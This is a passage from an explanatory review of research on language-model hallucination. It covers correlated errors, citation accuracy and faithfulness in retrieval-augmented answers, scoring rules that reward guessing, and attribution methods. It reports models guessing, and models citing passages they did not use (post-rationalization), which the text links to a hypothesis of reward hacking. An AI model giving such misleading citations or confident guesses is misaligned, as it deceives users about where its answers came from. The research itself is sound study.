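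Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and also that sixty-one is larger, both must be wrong about one of the claims. The test would miss two models that wrongly accept "Abe died in Tokyo" and reject "Abe did not die in Tokyo", because each model's answers are consistent with each other.

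Models often choose the same wrong answer too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second set of questions, which usually had more options and was tested on 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from especially tempting options or mistakes in the answer key.

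Neither can explain why models invent the same names when they write freely. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, a 2026 study of code in the programming language Rust, 55% of the invented module names appeared in more than one model's output, compared with 25% of other inventions.

*HalluScore* (2026) reports that GPT-5's hallucinations often overlapped with another model's on less than 35% of questions, while two DeepSeek models had an overlap of 65.8%. Although this looks more encouraging for stronger models than the multiple-choice results do, it measures whether models fail on the same questions, not whether they give the same wrong answer. A model that makes few errors also has fewer that could overlap with another's.

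Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. If N models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, a rough estimate of how many independent models they are worth is

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The correlation among the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was 0.391, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Nee and colleagues calculated that their seven commercial and open models were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

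A vote among models can't recover an answer that none of them gives. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice science questions that all of them got wrong. But users usually ask questions without offering options, such as where Abe died. When the same science questions were asked that way, there were some that every model got wrong.

None of these studies identified which shared errors came from learned correlations, but some probably did, because different training datasets have similar patterns of co-occurrence.

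### References produced from memory

A model could also name a source with its answer, but early chatbots often made their sources up. Zuccon and others (2023) found that 86% of one model's references were invented, and Chelli and others (2024) found rates of up to 91.4% when they tested ChatGPT and Bard.

Most later work gives the model documents to cite. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers and found 126 approaches that used outside evidence and 25 that relied on the model's parameters. Most of the 25 only tested existing models.

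In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to name documents they had learned from. They continued pre-training existing Qwen models on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents, each with a unique title. In the simplest version, passive indexing, the title appeared at the end of each document's text, and the model learned to predict it.

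Active indexing added practice on generated questions that linked titles and contents in both directions. Some questions named a document and asked about its contents. Others required an answer that combined several documents and cited each by title. The researchers then trained the models to include citations in their answers. During testing, software limited citations to existing titles, so the models could still cite the wrong document but couldn't invent one.

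The table shows citation precision, the share of citations that supported the answer or, for the last two rows, named the expected document.

| Documents | Passive indexing, 7 billion parameters | Active indexing, 7 billion parameters | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Fictional documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | not tested |

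Active indexing helped a lot, but about 70% of the citations still failed. GPT-4.1's zeros are partly a result of the test, because a language model had written some of the web pages' titles, which GPT-4.1 could never have seen, and the researchers couldn't restrict its output to the list. Wikipedia is easier because an article's title is often just the name of its subject.

In a separate test on the fictional documents, about 40% of the trained model's citations were correct even when many other titles matched the answer more closely, so the model wasn't simply guessing titles that sounded right. But recalling a title is much harder when answering a question than when reading the document. The model named the correct title 95.2% of the time when given a whole fictional document, but 54.2% of the time when given a question and its own answer.

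A correct citation from memory gives the reader somewhere to check the answer. If a model wrongly answered "Tokyo" but named a biography of Abe, the reader could open the biography and find "Kyoto". The citation doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from that document, because other documents may contain the same fact.

### Checking one claim at a time

A longer answer may mix true and false claims, so automatic checkers usually split it up. "Yutaka Abe was a Japanese film director who died in Tokyo" contains three claims: that he was Japanese, that he directed films and that he died in Tokyo. The checker searches for evidence on each and calculates

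factual precision = supported claims / all claims.

Here the result should be 2/3. The method needs many searches because a page of text may contain dozens of claims. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several variations: SAFE searches for every fact, VeriScore first sets aside unverifiable claims, and FaStFact skips some searches when its confidence is already high.

In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to manage the whole process. The model groups claims about the same subject, searches once for each group that contains a claim it is unsure about, and keeps a short note of the evidence for later claims. It needed about 3 searches per answer, while five older systems needed between 16 and 107.

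On two collections of long answers, EAVer's macro-F1 was 73.4 and 74.1 out of 100. This score gives equal weight to how well a checker identifies supported and unsupported claims. More worryingly, EAVer accepted 42% of the unsupported claims in one collection and 36% in the other. Claude Opus 4.8, without search, accepted 69% and 42%.

EAVer doesn't search when it is highly confident about every claim in a group. A learned correlation could make it confident that Abe died in Tokyo, and it would then approve the claim from parametric memory.

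A search can also mislead the checker. Zheng and colleagues give the example of checking whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a search finds pages that mention both years, and the checker can easily confuse them. A search for "Yutaka Abe died in Tokyo" could return many accurate pages that mention Abe and Tokyo, and the checker would have to notice that none gives Tokyo as his place of death. Searching for "Where did Yutaka Abe die?" would be safer, because the query doesn't contain the suspected answer.

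### How often models guess

Because these answers are hard to check, it matters how often a model answers when it should decline. OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, measures this with 4,326 short factual questions. In 2025, Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. A grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grader is usually another language model, because simple text comparison makes too many mistakes. Aguirre and colleagues point out that text comparison would reject "The answer to this question is A" when the expected answer is "A".

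*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a larger test from the firm Artificial Analysis, which also asks questions without supplying documents. Its "hallucination rate" is

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted).

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. When the test came out, GPT-5 at high effort and Grok 4 both answered 39% of questions correctly, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions and Grok 4 to about 39%.

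Current models still differ widely. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The share of a model's answers that are wrong depends on both its accuracy and its hallucination rate. Suppose a model has a hallucination rate of 59% and gives no partly correct answers. If it answers 80% of questions correctly, it gets 11.8% wrong and declines the rest, so about 13% of the answers it gives are wrong. If it answers only 40% correctly, about 47% of the answers it gives are wrong. A reader needs both figures to estimate how far to trust an answer, and even then the estimate applies only to questions like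 those in the test.

### Why scoring can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because of how developers score them. They calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training. Post-training could teach it to decline those questions, but most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such tests, a model with a 10% chance of being right scores an average of 0.1 points more by guessing than by declining.

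OpenAI illustrated the effect when it announced the paper. On SimpleQA, its older model o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the other 52%. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is

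p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. AA-Omniscience's main index subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

This rule discourages guesses that the model has reason to doubt, but a strong correlation can still make guessing worthwhile. In the surname example, the model gives each of its 1,000 answers a probability of 0.901, and 99 of them are wrong. With a threshold of 0.9, each error loses 9 points. Answering every question scores 901 − 891 = 10 points, so the model should still answer them all. With a threshold of 0.95, each error loses 19 points and the total falls to −980. The model should then decline every question, including the 901 it would have answered correctly.

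## Whether supplied documents and citations make answers checkable

If a model answers from a biography of Yutaka Abe and cites it, the reader can check the answer against the biography without having to look for a source. Supplied documents also make errors easier to diagnose, because an error must have come from the search, the document or the model's reading of it.

Both advantages are weaker if the model ignores the documents, answers from parametric memory, and then picks a passage to cite.

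### How retrieval-augmented generation works

The usual way to supply documents is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software splits a collection of text into short passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, a search method such as BM25 ranks the passages. The system then prompts the model with the question, the top few passages, and an instruction to answer from them.

Schreieder and colleagues point out that this basic design doesn't produce citations. Developers have to add them, typically by numbering the passages and telling the model to put a passage number after each claim. Other systems write the answer first and then look for sources, or let the model search while it writes.

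Each stage can fail. If the question is where Abe died, the search may return pages about his films that never mention his death. It may return a page that wrongly says he died in Tokyo. Or it may return a good biography that the model misreads because the biography also says Abe worked in Tokyo. Anyone who has the retrieved pages can tell these cases apart by reading them.

A model's memory can interfere during the search itself. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes used what they remembered to expand their searches. When a guess didn't fit the clues, GPT-5.5 tended to drop it, while Opus 4.7 often kept searching for more about the same guess. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), 26.7% of the web pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to open were on sites that hadn't come up in its earlier searches. Addresses that models recalled from memory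 failed significantly more often than those they found by searching.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) separates a small model's search problems from its reading problems. When the model saw more of each page, the share of its cited claims that the sources supported rose from 45% to 58%. Giving it the correct sources instead of search results didn't raise this share further, so the remaining errors came from reading. The model also cited only about 40% of the sources it should have, because of limits in its search.

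### Finding the stage that failed

Many current systems pass information through several models before it reaches the user. In a "deep research" system, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from them, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared what each component wrote with what it had received. The paper distinguished four errors: a sentence the input didn't support, a sentence that relied on uncited input, a missing citation, and an incomplete set of citations.

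In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 3.8% of the snippets copied from pages had lost important context, while 70.8% of the researcher component's sentences contained an error. Although the orchestrator component made errors in a smaller share of its sentences (30.9%), it introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited information and giving it the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes raised the share of adequately cited claims by about five percentage points.

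The study used only 20 research questions, and its automatic verdicts matched human ones on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. It is still good evidence that developers can often locate an error when they have a record of what each component read. Ordinary users don't have that record, because they see only the final report and its links.

### How well the links support the claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested those links. They had 14 models search the web and write reports on 130 questions, and then checked whether each link opened, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for some of the commercial models:

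| Model | Link opens | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who only checks that the link opens a page on the right subject will miss most of these failures. More searching made them more common. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that were supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links remained almost as reliable and relevant.

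The method may exaggerate the problem. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the model hadn't meant it to cover. A language model judged whether the citations supported the sentences and gave no credit in uncertain cases. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a different test, in which 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with search supported their claims. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested.

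Part of the trouble may be that models don't read much of what they cite. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) found that every tested model searched more often than it opened a page, which suggests that models take information from the short extracts in search results when they can. An extract might contain both "Abe" and "Tokyo" without the sentence that explains how they are connected.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

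Even a citation that passes such a check may misrepresent where the answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, which is close to the attribution standard of Rashkin and colleagues. A correct citation is also faithful if the model retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

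Suppose a model has two documents and writes that the capital of Germany is Berlin. One document says so, and the other says that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model took the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model already knew the answer and cites the first document because it agrees, the citation is correct but not faithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The reader sees the same text in both cases. Post-rationalization can also lead the model to cite the nightlife document only because it contains the word "Berlin".

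A correct citation is enough for a reader who opens a trustworthy source and reads it carefully. Faithfulness matters more when the sources disagree or the reader can't easily judge them. If four retrieved pages give Kyoto as the place where Abe died and one gives Tokyo, a model with a strong association between Abe and Tokyo might cite only the Tokyo page. The reader would get a false answer with a correct citation, and might never see the other four pages. Faithfulness also matters for diagnosis, because correcting a document won't fix an answer that came from memory.

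Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization by copying short phrases from a model's answer into documents that gave no evidence for them, then asking the question again. The model, Command R+, which was designed for retrieval-augmented generation, cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document and in 57% when it was a relevant document the model hadn't cited before.

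In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with stricter scoring. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still there. Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set about other web pages.

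They also showed why such a test needs a control. When they added the words to a passage that the model already cited for another sentence, the model still cited that passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the added words the figure was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model cited, so the high rates are not by themselves evidence of severe post-rationalization.

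Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited much more faithfully than the original model, and the test would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes that post-training may encourage bad citations because it rewards answers that look supported. Training agents only on rewards for correct answers wouldn't test this hypothesis.

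A citation that moves to a cartoon shows that the model chose its source by matching words, but not where the answer came from. The model could have taken the information about Ledger from the article and then cited the cartoon because its words matched.

### Changing a fact in the passages

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's answer came from the retrieved passages or from its memory. They took a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false value throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it gave the original value, which the passages no longer contained.

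For example, researchers changed the year of the film "Smokey and the Bandit" from 1977 to 1952 in the supplied passages. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1977 and cited three of those passages. When they changed the release date of the first iPhone to 1967, the model answered 1967, which is plainly wrong but faithful to the passages.

The researchers tested each of six models on 800 questions, with five passages per question. The table leaves out the cases they couldn't decide, such as answers that gave neither value.

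| Model | Claims from memory | Share of those claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% |

The two smallest models often left out citations altogether. The other four cited sources for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory and about as often for claims they took from the passages, so a reader can't tell the two kinds of claim apart by whether they have a citation.

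The rate depends on how far the false value is from the true one:

| Change in the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used for the main results) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Rejecting an impossible date is good judgement, so the smallest change probably gives the best estimate of how often a model answers from memory instead of the passages in normal use. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the test shows only which source the model follows when the two conflict. When they agree, either could be enough to produce the answer.

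The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, often pointed out the conflict. When the researchers changed the date of the last season of "Jersey Shore" to 2029, it gave that date but added that the date seemed unusually high and could be an error. It added a caveat like this in 140 cases, about a quarter of the total, while the other five models did so in six cases combined. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would have raised the 14B model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

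An earlier version of the experiment overstated the problem because the researchers had changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could still read "2016" in the heading "2016 Summer Olympics". When they also changed the titles and dropped questions that contained the value, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%. Three people then judged 120 answers from the 14B model without seeing the automatic labels, and their majority verdict matched the label for 83% of the answers.

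All six models are small by current standards. The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, but it may not keep rising in models hundreds of times larger, especially if those models are also better at detecting conflicts.

### Detecting answers from memory

Changing the passages requires running the model again, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a sign in the original answer. They first tried entailment models, which predict whether one text follows from another and are often used to check citations automatically. Their main checker had an average AUROC of 0.51 across the six language models, where 0.5 is chance, and three other checkers did little better.

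The researchers argue that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the check. This is a good reason to expect such checkers to fail in ordinary use, but it can't explain their failure in this experiment, because the edited passages no longer agreed with the remembered answers. Qwen2.5-7B gave 35 answers from memory, and none of them cited a passage containing the right value, yet the checker rated them as slightly better supported than the others. A checker that detected the difference between 1977 and 1952 would have done much better here, but it would not help with an unedited passage that contains 1977.

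A better method was to compare the model's word probabilities with and without the passages. At the position of the disputed value, it measures

entropy without the passages − entropy with the passages.

If a model's prediction of a year is uncertain without the passages, adding them might reduce the entropy from 4.6 to 0.1. If the model already predicts the year confidently without them, the entropy might fall only from 0.3 to 0.1, and the detector rates the answer as more likely to come from memory.

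| What the method measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Effect of the passages at the disputed value | 0.79 |
| Effect of the passages over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Effect of removing one passage at a time | about 0.61 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 |

An AUROC of 0.79 is still too low to act on. If a false alarm is as harmful as a missed case, more than half of the flagged claims must really come from memory for flagging to help. The best result on any model was 45%. If missing a case is c times as harmful as a false alarm, the required share falls to

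1 / (1 + c).

At a ratio of three to one, it is only 25%, and flagging reduced the total cost by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B but by 7% or less for the other five models. The detector's task was also easier because the researchers specified which value they had changed. When it had to check every number in an answer from Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

The main obstacle is that this method measures what the model knew rather than what it used. Without passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value for 220 of the claims. When the passages gave a false value for these claims, it followed the passages in 191 cases and its memory in 29. Among the claims it already knew, the AUROC was only 0.65.

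### Deleting passages

Other methods try to find the source of an answer by deleting text. The simplest is leave-one-out attribution, which removes one passage or sentence at a time and measures how much less probable the answer becomes. For source i and answer R, the score is

log p(R | all sources) − log p(R | all sources except i).

As with training documents, scoring one source at a time can miss the combined effect of several that say the same thing. Suppose two passages say that Abe died in Kyoto, and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.95. Removing either passage might lower the probability only to 0.94, a drop of 0.01 in natural log probability. Removing both might lower it to 0.30, a drop of 1.15 on the same scale.

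Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, removed random sets of sentences instead. Their method measures the probability p of the original answer each time and fits the formula

log [p / (1 − p)] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_dv_d.

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it isn't, and the weight wᵢ is that sentence's score. The fitting procedure pushes most of the weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. This takes much less computing than leave-one-out. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences, instead of 98 deletions. *AttriBoT* (2024) makes leave-one-out faster by running it on a smaller substitute model, but the scores match the original model less well.

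ContextCite helps find text the model misread. If a biography says Abe worked in Tokyo and the model wrongly answers that he died there, the sentence about his work should get a high score even though it doesn't support the answer. The method also finds malicious instructions hidden in a document. In tests, it ranked the malicious instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time.

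If an answer came from memory, deleting the passages should make little difference, and ContextCite should give none of them a high score. But when Abbas and colleagues tested ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC for separating claims drawn from memory and claims drawn from the passages was 0.51, no better than guessing. Leave-one-out had an AUROC of 0.54 on the same claims and between 0.54 and 0.67 across the six models.

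Deleting a supplied passage doesn't show which source a model follows when the passage conflicts with its memory. Suppose a model learned in training that Abe died in Kyoto and is also given a biography that says so. If a tester deletes the biography, the model still answers "Kyoto", so the answer seems to come from memory. But this shows only that the model could have answered without the biography. If the tester instead changes "Kyoto" to "Osaka" in the biography, the same model may well answer "Osaka", which would show that it follows the biography when the two disagree.

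### Training models to remember less

Developers could avoid some of this difficulty by building models that memorise little. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the training text with labels such as "PERSON74", but left numbers and dates unchanged. Each name kept the same label throughout a document, so a model could follow who did what without learning facts about anyone in particular.

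They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the training text was anonymised. These scores are for a pair with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion word parts. The tests are standard collections of factual questions.

| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, no document | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| SQuAD, no document | 24.7 | 1.1 |
| LAMA, document supplied | 36.6 | 42.4 |
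| SQuAD, document supplied | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| Natural Questions, BM25 search | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, BM25 search | 52.8 | 63.4 |

The knowledgeless model could answer almost nothing from memory, but it did better than the ordinary model when it had documents. When the models could decide whether to search, the knowledgeless model searched on 56% of the Natural Questions, compared with 41% for the ordinary model, and its rate of unsupported answers was 13.2%, compared with 21.5%.

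Training on anonymised text should also remove many shortcuts that depend on names. When names are replaced with labels like "PERSON74", a model can't predict a birthplace from a Russian surname or connect Abe with Tokyo.

However, such a model depends almost entirely on the documents it gets. If the search fails, it has little else to draw on, even for well-known facts. It also works best when software anonymises each question and document and restores the names afterwards. On a fact-checking test, its score fell from 93.8 to 89.6 when it read real names instead. The anonymising software missed 10% to 13% of names in the training text, and it could give "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" different labels.

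Existing models are harder to change. When Cohen and colleagues continued training an ordinary model on anonymised text, its closed-book score fell only from 34.1 to 28.5, while a model trained on such text from the start scored 2.9. Their largest experiment used 20 billion word parts, which is tiny by commercial standards, and they fine-tuned every model on each test. It isn't clear that the gains would carry over to a large general-purpose chatbot.

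Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, kept the names but taught models to search during pre-training. They inserted search queries and results into ordinary documents, just before facts that the results might help predict. Training penalised errors in predicting the documents and queries, but not the results, so the models learned to use the results without being pushed to memorise them. The largest model had 3.3 billion parameters.

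These models did worse than comparable ordinary models on closed-book questions but better when they had evidence. They also followed false evidence more readily. In one test, the researchers edited a passage to say that Albert Einstein was born in 1889 instead of 1879, and measured how far this shifted a model's preference between the two years. Across 1,000 facts, false passages shifted the search-trained models' preferences more than those of the ordinary models. Such a model would be more likely to follow a biography of Abe, whether it correctly said "Kyoto" or wrongly said "Tokyo".
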